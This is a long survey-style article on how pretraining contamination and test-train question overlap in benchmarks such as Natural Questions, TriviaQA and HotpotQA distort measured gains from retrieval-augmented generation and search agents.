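# Pretraining contamination of question-answering benchmarks and its effect on measured gains from retrieval and search

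## Question-answering benchmarks and the gain from retrieval

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to compare systems that answer factual questions. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, released between 2017 and 2019, are among the best known. Researchers often use them to show that a language model does better when it can look things up. Pretraining contamination undermines this use because a model that saw the test questions or the underlying facts during training can answer from memory. Its score is then a poor measure of how well it looks things up.

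### Memory, retrieval and search

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Developers hide some of the words in a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's numerical weights until it predicts the missing words well. The model learns many facts from the text, even though nobody has marked them, because the missing word is often a name or a date.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, tested how well T5, a family of Google models, could answer questions with no text to consult. During pretraining, T5 filled in blanks in sentences like "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882". The researchers then trained it briefly on question-answer pairs (fine-tuning) before testing it. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 25.9% for a model with 220 million weights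 to 32.6% for one with 11 billion. They also gave the largest model extra practice filling in names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, and its score on TriviaQA's official test rose from 50.1% to 60.5%, although that practice included no trivia questions. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without a document or tool.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model something to read. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and picks the few passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's. A second model, the generator, receives each passage joined to the question and writes an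 answer. One variant of the system scores a candidate answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the $k$ retrieved passages, $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight that the retriever gives a passage, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the generator writes $y$ after reading it. Many later systems skip the sum. They place the top passages together in the prompt of a general-purpose language model, the backbone model, which reads them and answers.

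In either design, the answer depends on the reader model's weights as well as on the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer.

A search agent is a language model that issues several queries, reads the results and decides when to answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the version that many later papers copy. The model writes out some reasoning and then either a query or a final answer, each between its own pair of markers. When the model writes a query, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues until it answers or reaches its limit on actions. It is prompted to search if it lacks some knowledge. In training, which uses reinforcement learning, the model tries each question repeatedly and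 the software rewards only correct final answers, so an answer from memory receives the same reward as one from a document.

### Where the questions come from

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built the benchmark in *Natural Questions* from real Google queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short period. They kept queries that had a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results. Annotators, about 50 in all, then read each question beside its page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and inside it a short answer if there was one. For example, the short answer to "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" is "jet-black". Annotators found a short answer or a yes/no answer for only 36% of the questions. The public release has 307,373 training questions and 7,830 development questions, and Google held back a further 7,842 as a private test set.

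Almost no retrieval researchers use the dataset in that form, because it gives the system the right page. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made the open version in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They removed the pages and kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. The official test answers were private, so they took their test questions from the original development set. Papers therefore report results on 3,610 questions that anyone could download with their answers.

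Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from 95,956 question-answer pairs collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One example is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" (Jack Higgins). They gathered supporting documents afterwards by searching Bing for each question and adding Wikipedia pages on the people and things it mentioned. They had to remove the trivia sites from the Bing results, along with any page whose address contained "trivia", "question" or "answer". This was a sensible precaution, because the questions had been online next to their answers before the dataset existed. The open version of TriviaQA, which draws on a larger unfiltered release, has 11,313 test questions.

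HotpotQA is the most artificial of the three. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) used the links between Wikipedia articles to find pairs of related paragraphs, showed each pair to crowdworkers, and asked for a question that needs both. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the band's album "Apple". A reader has to learn from one paragraph that this was Andrew Wood, and from another that Wood had sung in Malfunkshun. Other questions compare two entities, for example by asking which of two basketball players played for more teams. Workers also marked the sentences that support each answer, so the dataset includes gold evidence (documents marked as supporting the correct answer).

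HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. The development set and two test sets each contain 7,405 questions that Yang and colleagues' own model, a strong one for 2018, could not answer with confidence. Systems are tested either with the two gold paragraphs mixed in with eight distractors or in a harder setting where they must find the gold paragraphs in all of Wikipedia.

Four smaller or newer sets usually accompany these, with sizes that *Model What Matters* (2026) lists and descriptions that *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) supplies:

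- 2WikiMultiHopQA has 12,576 test questions that combine facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a structured database of facts.
- MuSiQue has 2,417 questions of two to four steps, which its makers filtered to remove those with a shortcut.
- PopQA has 14,267 questions built from Wikidata entries, many of them about obscure subjects.
- Bamboogle has only 125, all handwritten and hard to answer by keyword search.

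### Scoring, and what counts as a gain

The usual score is exact match, the percentage of questions for which the system's answer matches any reference answer. Before comparing them, software lowercases the answers, strips punctuation and articles, and collapses spaces. If the reference is "jet-black", the answer "The Jet-Black" matches, but "black" does not.

Exact-match scoring is easy to run and repeatable, but rather strict. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 Natural Questions answers that it had marked wrong for their T5 model. In 20 cases the model had phrased a correct answer differently, in 20 others the reference list lacked a valid answer, and 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. They expected these problems to affect systems that copy answers from documents less, because the reference answers are themselves spans of documents. If so, exact match somewhat exaggerates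 the benefit of retrieval.

The vocabulary for that benefit comes from school exams. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval or tools. Open-book accuracy is the share it answers correctly when it is given retrieved documents or can search. The retrieval gain is the difference:

$$\text{retrieval gain} = \text{open-book accuracy} - \text{closed-book accuracy}$$

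on the same questions and, unless stated otherwise, for the same model.

In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, a model answers 70 correctly from memory, for a closed-book accuracy of 35%. With retrieved passages it answers 116 correctly, or 58%, so the retrieval gain is 23 percentage points. The passages might have supplied 56 answers that the model lacked and misled it on 10 questions that it had answered correctly from memory, a net gain of 46 out of 200, or 23 points. The other 60 correct answers count toward both scores, but the open-book score alone doesn't show that the model could answer those questions without the passages.

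Real gains from retrieval vary a great deal between datasets. *ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports exact-match scores for the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. In the table, "closed" means that the model answered directly, and "open" means that it received passages from a single retrieval step. The gain is the open score minus the closed score.

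| Dataset | 7B closed | 7B open | 7B gain | 3B closed | 3B open | 3B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.4 | 34.9 | +21.5 | 10.6 | 34.8 | +24.2 |
| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 58.5 | +17.7 | 28.8 | 54.4 | +25.6 |
| PopQA | 14.0 | 39.2 | +25.2 | 10.8 | 38.7 | +27.9 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 29.9 | +11.6 | 14.9 | 25.5 | +10.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.0 | 23.5 | −1.5 | 24.4 | 22.6 | −1.8 |
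| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 5.8 | +2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | +2.7 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, retrieval made both models slightly worse, probably because one search with the original question rarely finds the second page needed to answer it.

The measured gain from retrieval depends heavily on which closed-book score is used as the baseline. When the same 7B model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its Natural Questions score fell from 13.4% to 4.8%. After reinforcement learning without a search engine, it reached 27.0%. Against these baselines, the open-book score of 34.9% would be a gain of 30.1 or 7.9 points. The 7.9-point figure is not strictly a retrieval gain, because it compares an untuned model with retrieval to a fine-tuned model without it.

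Some of the spread may come from answer format. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) ran the untuned 3B base model as a search agent on Natural Questions. The model produced a properly marked answer to 53% of the questions, compared with 98% after reinforcement learning. Exact match scores an unmarked answer as zero, even if the model had stored the correct one.

### Four comparisons

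Researchers use these scores to compare one model with and without retrieval, two retrievers paired with the same model, two models paired with the same retriever, and a smaller model with retrieval against a larger model without it. Each comparison supports a different conclusion.

The table above gives the comparison of one model with and without retrieval. People take the difference as the value of looking things up.

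When two retrievers are tested with the same backbone, the one with the higher score is assumed to be better. Lee and colleagues found that their learned retriever beat BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, by 6 to 19 points on datasets whose question writers did not know the answer, such as Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, whose question writers did know the answer, BM25 was good enough. With the Qwen backbones, Li and colleagues also found that BM25 did worse, but three modern vector-based retrievers scored almost the same. They attribute the similar scores to questions about named entities being easy to search for. The backbones may also have already contained many of the answers, which would narrow the gap between any two retrievers.

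When two models use the same retriever, a difference in their scores can come from memorization as well as from use of the evidence, though it is often credited only to the latter. On TriviaQA, the 7B Qwen model beats the 3B model by 4.1 points with retrieval and by 12.0 points without it. The larger model has certainly memorized more and may also read the evidence better, but the scores with retrieval don't separate the two effects.

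RAG became known mainly for outperforming a larger closed-book model. In Lewis and colleagues' comparison, RAG scored 44.5% on Natural Questions with a generator of 400 million weights, while the best T5 model, with 11 billion weights and no retrieval, scored 36.6%. This suggests that a searchable encyclopedia can replace many weights, but only if the larger model's score fairly measures what a model of its size learns from general text.

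### Old tests for new systems

These datasets are still standard. Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1 on all seven, and later papers adopted the same suite. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) evaluated agents on the full 51,713 questions, with exact match as the main score and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. In November, Chandradevan and colleagues used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA to test which skills reinforcement learning improves in a search agent. Reinforcement learning raised scores by up to 32 points, and better search queries accounted for at most about 15% of that gain. A higher open-book score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent searches better. Harder web-search tests such as BrowseComp and tests about invented entities such as FictionalHot now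 exist, but they have not replaced the classic sets.

The benchmarks' source material and answers were public before developers trained the models now being tested. The trivia websites were online before 2017, Wikipedia is routinely included in pretraining text, and the datasets, with reference answers, became free to download between 2017 and 2019. A model may therefore have seen a test question itself (question leakage) or only text that states the answer (fact exposure). *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on HotpotQA questions without documents. GPT-5 answered 50.0% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 31.1%. None of these correct answers came from retrieval, but the percentages alone do not show whether the models had seen the questions, had seen the facts, or in some cases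 had guessed between two options.

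## Seeing the test question versus knowing the fact

Some researchers count both question leakage and fact exposure as contamination and others count only question leakage, so one paper can call a model contaminated and another can call it clean. The TriviaQA question "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" (answer: Jack Higgins) illustrates four things that the training text might contain:

- Question with answer: a quiz page with the question and "Jack Higgins" underneath.
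- Question alone: a page with the question but no answer.
- Reworded question: a page that asks "Which author gave us The Eagle Has Landed?" and names Higgins.
- Fact only: an article mentioning that Higgins wrote the novel, when no page in the training data asks who did.

A page that contains the test question counts as question leakage, even if the question is reworded or the answer is missing. An article that states the fact without the question counts as fact exposure.

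When a test question appears in training text, the answer is usually beside it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched three large collections of training text for items from 24 benchmarks and used a language model to sort the matches. Depending on the collection, 58% to 83% of the matches had the question and the answer in the benchmark's own format, and another 2% to 6% gave the answer in different words. The question appeared without its answer in 11% to 30% of the matches. The 24 benchmarks did not include Natural Questions, TriviaQA or HotpotQA, so their proportions may differ.

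### How published definitions divide the cases

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) adopts an early distinction between training data that contains only the test inputs and data that also contains the answers. This distinction has no category for text that states a fact without asking about it. Later taxonomies cover such text but differ in how they treat it.

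Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leaked information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example. They include paraphrases but exclude questions without answers, because training on unlabelled test inputs is an established technique (transductive learning), though they accept that it can raise scores. They exclude a dataset's raw source text for the same reason. Excluding source text fits poorly with their definition, since an article that names a novel's author gives a very strong signal for the answer to a question about who wrote it.

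A survey by Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, ranks four levels of exposure from most to least severe: label (test data with answers), data (test data without answers), information (facts about the benchmark, such as how often each answer occurs) and semantic (content on the same topic or from the same source). The milder levels are harder to detect.

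*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts exposure by the precaution that would have prevented it. Exposure is direct if the test item reached the training data in any form, and derivative if only the item's source document did. Keeping a test set private prevents only direct exposure. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, uses a language model to compare each question with texts found by a search, using criteria close to the four cases above.

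| Training text contains | Palavalli and colleagues | Xu, Guan and colleagues | Angulo and colleagues | *BenchMarker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with answer | Contamination | Label level | Direct | Exact match |
| Question alone | Not contamination | Data level | Direct | Question match |
| Reworded question with answer | Contamination | Semantic level (not stated outright) | Direct | Exact match if nearly verbatim, otherwise partial match |
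| Fact only | Not contamination | Semantic level | Derivative | Partial match |

### Reworded questions and "soft" contamination

Developers usually clean training data by searching for runs of words that it shares with a test set (n-gram matching), which can miss paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many near-equivalents remain. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that matches a test item in content but not in wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. "Soft" contamination is training on such duplicates.

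Researchers searched the published training data of Olmo 3. Their 260-gigabyte sample covered 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later fine-tuning data. They converted the sample and the test items into vectors and kept the training texts closest to each item. A language model then judged 100 candidates per item from each of five training datasets, and a stronger model rechecked those the first model accepted.

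Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed 17% to 30% of the looser matches in a hand-labelled sample. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates, and a problem counts as duplicated if just one of its hundreds of candidates passes, so the CodeForces figure could be somewhat too high despite the second check. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were real duplicates.

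The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy on both halves rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and exact copies raised it no more than semantic duplicates did. Texts that were only similar made little difference. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

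A more realistic experiment included four duplicates each of some MuSR problems per 10,000 fine-tuning examples. By the end of training, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the problems without duplicates than they did after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of that difference came from a late drop in accuracy in the clean run.

None of these benchmarks tests factual recall, and the results may not carry over to it. Training on a reworded logic puzzle can teach a model a method that works on other puzzles, whereas a reworded trivia question teaches only one answer and perhaps the form an answer should take. The definition of a semantic duplicate is also too broad for trivia. If a text counts as a duplicate whenever learning it lets the model solve the test item, then a plain sentence saying that Higgins wrote the novel counts too. For factual questions, it is more workable to count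 a text only if it asks the question.

A model that answers a question but fails a paraphrase of it may have memorized the original wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes did this, but in many other cases they failed the original and answered the paraphrase. Some of the apparent contamination may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

### Three hard cases

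If a quiz site still shows the Higgins question and a developer's web crawler collected the page, the training data contains the question and its answer. This is question leakage, even if the developer deleted every copy of the TriviaQA files.

The rule proposed by Angulo and colleagues gives conflicting answers for the quiz page. They call exposure direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, and they assume this holds whenever the test item itself is in the training data. But the quiz page is older than TriviaQA, so keeping the test set private would not have prevented the exposure. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a similar problem with PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The training data predated the test set's release but contained some of the web pages that the test's writers had used.

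Suppose that a model's training data included both Wikipedia pages behind HotpotQA's question about Andrew Wood's former band. The model has seen both of the facts it needs, but perhaps no text that answers the whole question. In that case, it would have to combine the two facts to answer correctly from memory, which is why Angulo and colleagues recommend questions that draw on several sources as a defence against derivative exposure. The defence fails if a third page, such as a biography of Wood, states both facts together. HotpotQA's gold evidence can't rule that out, because it covers only the two chosen paragraphs.

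The GPT-3 paper also gives a well-known example of training data that contained the facts behind test questions but not the questions themselves. An automatic search flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension sets, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP, for overlap with the training data. The researchers checked a number of the overlaps by hand and found that in every case the training data contained the source passage but not the question-answer pair. They concluded that the model had gained only background information and could not have memorized the answer to a specific question.

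For a reading test, it is mostly right not to count an item as contaminated when only its passage was in the training data, because the model receives the passage with the question anyway. *Latxa* (2024), which describes a language model for Basque, likewise doesn't count such items. But if a researcher removes the passages and uses SQuAD questions to test retrieval, the same overlap matters a great deal, because the passages contain the answers.

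Other researchers count this kind of overlap as contamination. Xu, Liu and colleagues report that 40% of SQuAD is contaminated in one of their text collections, but for reading-comprehension sets they searched for the passages, not the questions. Their figure therefore measures fact exposure, and question leakage could be far smaller.

### Whether knowing the fact spoils a benchmark

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) takes a broad view of contamination, which includes any related information that is enough to point a model to the answer. Applied to a retrieval benchmark, the case for this view runs as follows:

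1. Researchers use the benchmark to measure retrieval.
2. A model that already knows an answer needs no retrieval to give it.
3. So the score does not measure retrieval.

The argument applies equally whether the model learned the answer from an encyclopedia article or a leaked test file. However, the argument's conclusion is too strong unless the model knows all the answers. If a model can answer 40% of the questions from memory, its correct answers to those questions are not evidence of good retrieval, but the other 60% still test retrieval.

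Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that knowing facts is a legitimate ability and that only the claim made from the score is wrong. Roberts and colleagues used Natural Questions and TriviaQA to measure parametric knowledge, and for that purpose a score based on facts learned from Wikipedia is valid. Palavalli and colleagues treat knowledge from training data as essential to closed-book question answering. Angulo and colleagues generalize the principle, counting prior access as contamination only if it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the ability being claimed.

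This reply is convincing, partly because almost every correct closed-book answer would count as contaminated under the broad view. A model can hardly know who wrote a novel without having read it somewhere. But the score is still not a good measure of retrieval, and question leakage is still a problem in a test of knowledge. The questions are a sample of the many facts a model might know, so a model that has studied the sample will look more knowledgeable than it is.

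| Claim made from the score | If the questions leaked | If only the facts were in training |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows many facts | Overstated | Fair |
| The model understands a passage it is given | Overstated | Mostly fair, though memory can hide misreading |
| The system finds and uses evidence | Unsupported where the model remembers the answer | Unsupported where the model remembers the answer |

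### Inferring contamination from a closed-book score

Researchers often treat a high closed-book score as a sign of contamination. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) studied search systems in which a main agent splits up a question, sub-agents look up the parts, and a separate model writes the answer from their reports. They wanted an answering model that would rely on the reports, so they tested two candidates without retrieval on 3,869 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, PopQA and Bamboogle. DeepSeek (presumably V4-Flash, which they use elsewhere) reached 36.65% exact match, against 18.58% for Qwen3-32B. They concluded that DeepSeek's pretraining data overlapped substantially with the benchmarks and chose Qwen3-32B.

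If "overlap" means that DeepSeek had seen the test questions, the score can't establish it. Suppose that a share $\ell$ of the questions leaked, and that the model answers a share $a_\ell$ of the leaked questions and a share $a_u$ of the others. Its closed-book accuracy is

$$A = \ell\, a_\ell + (1-\ell)\, a_u$$

and the experiment measures only $A$. One possibility is that nothing leaked and DeepSeek simply knew 36.65% of the answers. Another is that 22% of the questions leaked, DeepSeek remembered all of those, and on the rest it did no better than Qwen3-32B's 18.58%. Both produce the same score.

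Wide knowledge is a plausible explanation because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much larger than Qwen3-32B. It has 284 billion weights, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), although it uses only 13 billion of them at a time. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion. Size alone can raise closed-book accuracy, as the T5 experiments showed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report, also states that the base version of V4-Flash outperforms a larger predecessor, especially on world knowledge. But the developer measured world knowledge with benchmarks that could themselves have leaked, which weakens this evidence.

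Answer format probably explains little of the gap, because DeepSeek's lead was even wider on F1 (46.21 to 26.44), which gives partial credit for shared words. Lucky guesses on questions that compare two entities may explain some of the gap.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for leakage by giving base models (models before fine-tuning) a few benchmark questions and letting them keep writing, to see whether they would produce other test items word for word. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 0.3% of TriviaQA's test items with their answers, while Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. So DeepSeek shows little sign of having memorized TriviaQA's test set. However, TriviaQA isn't one of the five datasets in the closed-book comparison, and Qin and colleagues caution that even a result of zero would not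 prove the training data clean. A model may also remember the answer to a leaked question without being able to recite the question.

Qwen3-32B was a sensible choice whichever explanation is right, because an answering model that already knows the answers makes it hard to see how much the search helps. When each model worked as a single search agent on the same questions, DeepSeek scored 37.24%, a gain of 0.6 points from retrieval, and Qwen3-32B scored 31.38%, a gain of 12.8 points. Cai and colleagues say that Qwen3-32B's correct answers depend on the evidence supplied, but it answered about 720 of the 3,869 questions correctly with no evidence.

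They had also tried to remove questions that a model could answer from memory, by excluding 256 that the main agent answered without searching. DeepSeek could still answer about 1,400 of the remaining questions without retrieval. An agent may well search for something it already knows, and the filter would miss those questions.

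## Questions repeated between training and test sets

A dataset's training split can leak its test questions, even though researchers who fine-tune on it assume those questions are new. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) found in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* that about 30% of test questions had a paraphrase in the training split. Their scores also show that this overlap changes how retrieval compares with memory.

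### Finding the repeats

The study covered the open versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, plus WebQuestions, an older set of 5,810 search-engine questions with answers from the Freebase database. All three datasets were split at random, and no test question appears word for word in the training split.

The researchers counted an answer as overlapping if it was also the answer to some training question, which software can check. They counted a question as overlapping only if a training question paraphrased it and had the same answer, which took human judgment. They sampled 1,000 test questions from each dataset. Software listed up to 50 training questions for each test question whose answers matched, contained or formed part of the test answer, and three expert annotators looked for paraphrases among them. When two annotators labelled the same 100 examples, they agreed on 93%.

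| Dataset | Test questions also in training | Test answers also in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because it accepts 13.7 forms of each answer on average, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions.

Of 100 overlapping pairs the researchers examined, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" appears in the training split as "who played pink in the movie the wall", and the answer to both is Bob Geldof. A few pairs are looser. In WebQuestions, the annotators matched a question about where Bin Laden was killed with one asking in which country, although the best answers differ (Abbottabad and Pakistan). The method would miss repeats whose answers shared no wording, and the researchers treat their figures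 as lower bounds.

### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues then split each test set into repeated questions, new questions whose answers appear in the training set, and new questions with new answers. The table compares RAG with the closed-book T5 model with 11 billion weights, which its developers had fine-tuned on each dataset's questions.

| Exact match (%) | All questions | Repeated question | New question, seen answer | New question, new answer |
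|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Natural Questions: T5 | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Difference | +7.9 | −6.5 | +12.7 | +15.4 |
| WebQuestions: RAG | 45.5 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 21.1 |
| WebQuestions: T5 | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| Difference | +0.8 | −1.1 | +1.3 | −0.9 |

On Natural Questions, RAG beats T5 by 7.9 points overall because it does much better on new questions, despite doing worse on repeated ones. Repeated questions make up about 32.5% of the test set, new questions whose answers appear in the training set 31.1%, and new questions with new answers 36.4%. Weighting the score differences by these shares gives a lead of 7.4 points, close to the reported one. Without the repeated questions, the lead would be about 14 points, so they roughly halved the apparent advantage of retrieval. By the same weighting, repeated questions accounted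 for about 71% of T5's correct answers and 54% of RAG's.

The other two retrieval systems in the study also scored lower than T5 on the repeated questions. Even Fusion-in-Decoder, which processes 100 passages at once and scored 51.4% overall, reached only 71.3% on them.

WebQuestions doesn't show this pattern. RAG and T5 score almost the same in every group. T5 leads by 1.1 points on repeated questions, but with about 275 of them in the sample, that is a difference of three questions. On questions with new answers, T5 scored 22.0%, compared with 9.4% on Natural Questions. It may have learned more of the relevant facts in pretraining, since many WebQuestions questions are about well-known subjects, such as which currency to take to Turkey.

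T5's developers fine-tuned it on the development questions as well as the training questions, which gave it about 10% more data. The annotators did not search the development questions for repeats, so some questions in the "new" groups may have been repeats for T5. If so, RAG's lead over T5 on truly new questions is larger than the table shows. T5 has no TriviaQA scores in the study because its developers had split that dataset differently.

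RAG and T5 are also different models, so the differences above are not strictly retrieval gains. The researchers also fine-tuned BART, a smaller language model, to answer without documents. This allows a closer comparison because RAG's generator is a version of BART.

| RAG minus closed-book BART (points) | All questions | Repeated question | New question, seen answer | New question, new answer |
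|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +18.0 | +3.1 | +24.7 | +24.0 |
| TriviaQA | +30.1 | +15.4 | +38.4 | +28.4 |
| WebQuestions | +18.1 | +9.5 | +25.1 | +19.5 |

Here retrieval helps least on repeated questions in all three datasets, including WebQuestions. Repeated questions generally reduce the gain from retrieval, but whether they reduce it enough for the closed-book model to score higher depends on the model and the dataset.

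The groups also differ in difficulty. Questions with new answers are less often about countries, numbers and public figures, so some of the drop in scores probably reflects rarer subjects. But memorization clearly explains much of BART's performance. On Natural Questions, the model scored 67.6% on repeated questions and 0.8% on those with new answers. The researchers also built a system that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. It scored 69.4% on the repeated questions and 26.7% overall, just ahead of BART's 26.5%.

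*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) further divided the new questions into those that recombine elements seen in training and those about entities absent from it.

### Training splits in fine-tuned language models

Few researchers now fine-tune a model just to answer Natural Questions from memory. But developers may still include the training splits in instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a general-purpose model on a large mixture of tasks. If the mixture includes the Natural Questions training split, the model has been trained on paraphrases of about a third of the test questions, even if the developer removed the test file.

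A baseline that Jin and colleagues trained for Search-R1 gives a rough indication of the effect. They fine-tuned the 7B Qwen2.5 model, without search, on the training splits of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Its closed-book accuracy rose from 13.4% to 31.8% on Natural Questions, but only from 18.3% to 21.7% on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, it fell from 40.8% to 35.4%. Retrieval appears to add 21.5 points on Natural Questions when compared with the model before fine-tuning, but only 3.1 points when compared with the fine-tuned model.

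A general improvement in answering short questions would have raised the TriviaQA score too, so the rise on Natural Questions probably came from something specific to that dataset, such as repeated questions or the way its answers are worded. Reinforcement learning on the same data, also without search, did raise the TriviaQA score, to 53.7%. That improvement can't come from repeats within TriviaQA. The training must have made the model better at producing facts it had already learned, or at giving them in the expected form.

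Developers can screen fine-tuning data for benchmark questions, but n-gram matching would miss many of these repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an example that matches runs of eight words, but the two questions about Pink share no run longer than four. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough filter for fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. It compares each prompt with benchmark questions by shared words and vector similarity, then passes close matches to Claude Opus 4.6, which rates how serious the overlap is. The filter can catch paraphrases, but only of questions in the benchmarks the developers chose to include.

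### Retrievers and embedding models

Developers also use training splits for the retriever, usually to train its embedding model to place each question's vector close to that of a passage that answers it. If a test question paraphrases a training question, the retriever has already been trained to find the right passage. This raises open-book accuracy and leaves closed-book accuracy unchanged, so it inflates the measured gain from retrieval, while overlap with a closed-book model's training data reduces that gain.

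Retrieval models are commonly trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trains on about 58,000 queries from the Natural Questions training set and includes Natural Questions in its tests as familiar data. *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025) lists several widely used models trained on Natural Questions or other parts of BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests from different fields, and warns that this makes comparisons unfair. According to *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), the second version of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) dropped Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a large set of web-search queries, because developers often fine-tune on them.

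Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how the benchmark's maintainers tried to make this visible. They give each model a zero-shot score:

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number that the model trained on. A model trained on one dataset out of 20 scores 95%. The maintainers at first hid every model below 100% unless its training data was unknown, but users objected that this punished developers for being open. They also report that the top models on the older English leaderboard got there by training on benchmark tasks. The score is coarse, because it treats a dataset with many repeated questions the same as one with none.

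*HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a multilingual retrieval benchmark, argues that training on a dataset's training split is not strict leakage, because the model never sees which passages answer the test questions. It accepts that familiarity with the dataset may still raise scores. The distinction is weaker for Natural Questions, because when a test question paraphrases a training question, the same passage will often answer both.

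### How retrievers do on unfamiliar data

If retrievers owe part of their scores to familiar training data, they should do worse on data unlike it. Some vector-based retrievers still beat keyword search on such data. In *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Dense Retrieval with Query Likelihood Modeling* (2025), retrievers built on large language models and trained only on MS MARCO beat the keyword method BM25 on BEIR. The best averaged 0.542 on nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that vector-based retrievers beat keyword search on familiar data and consistently lose to it on unfamiliar data, such as biomedical questions, but this is out of date as a general rule.

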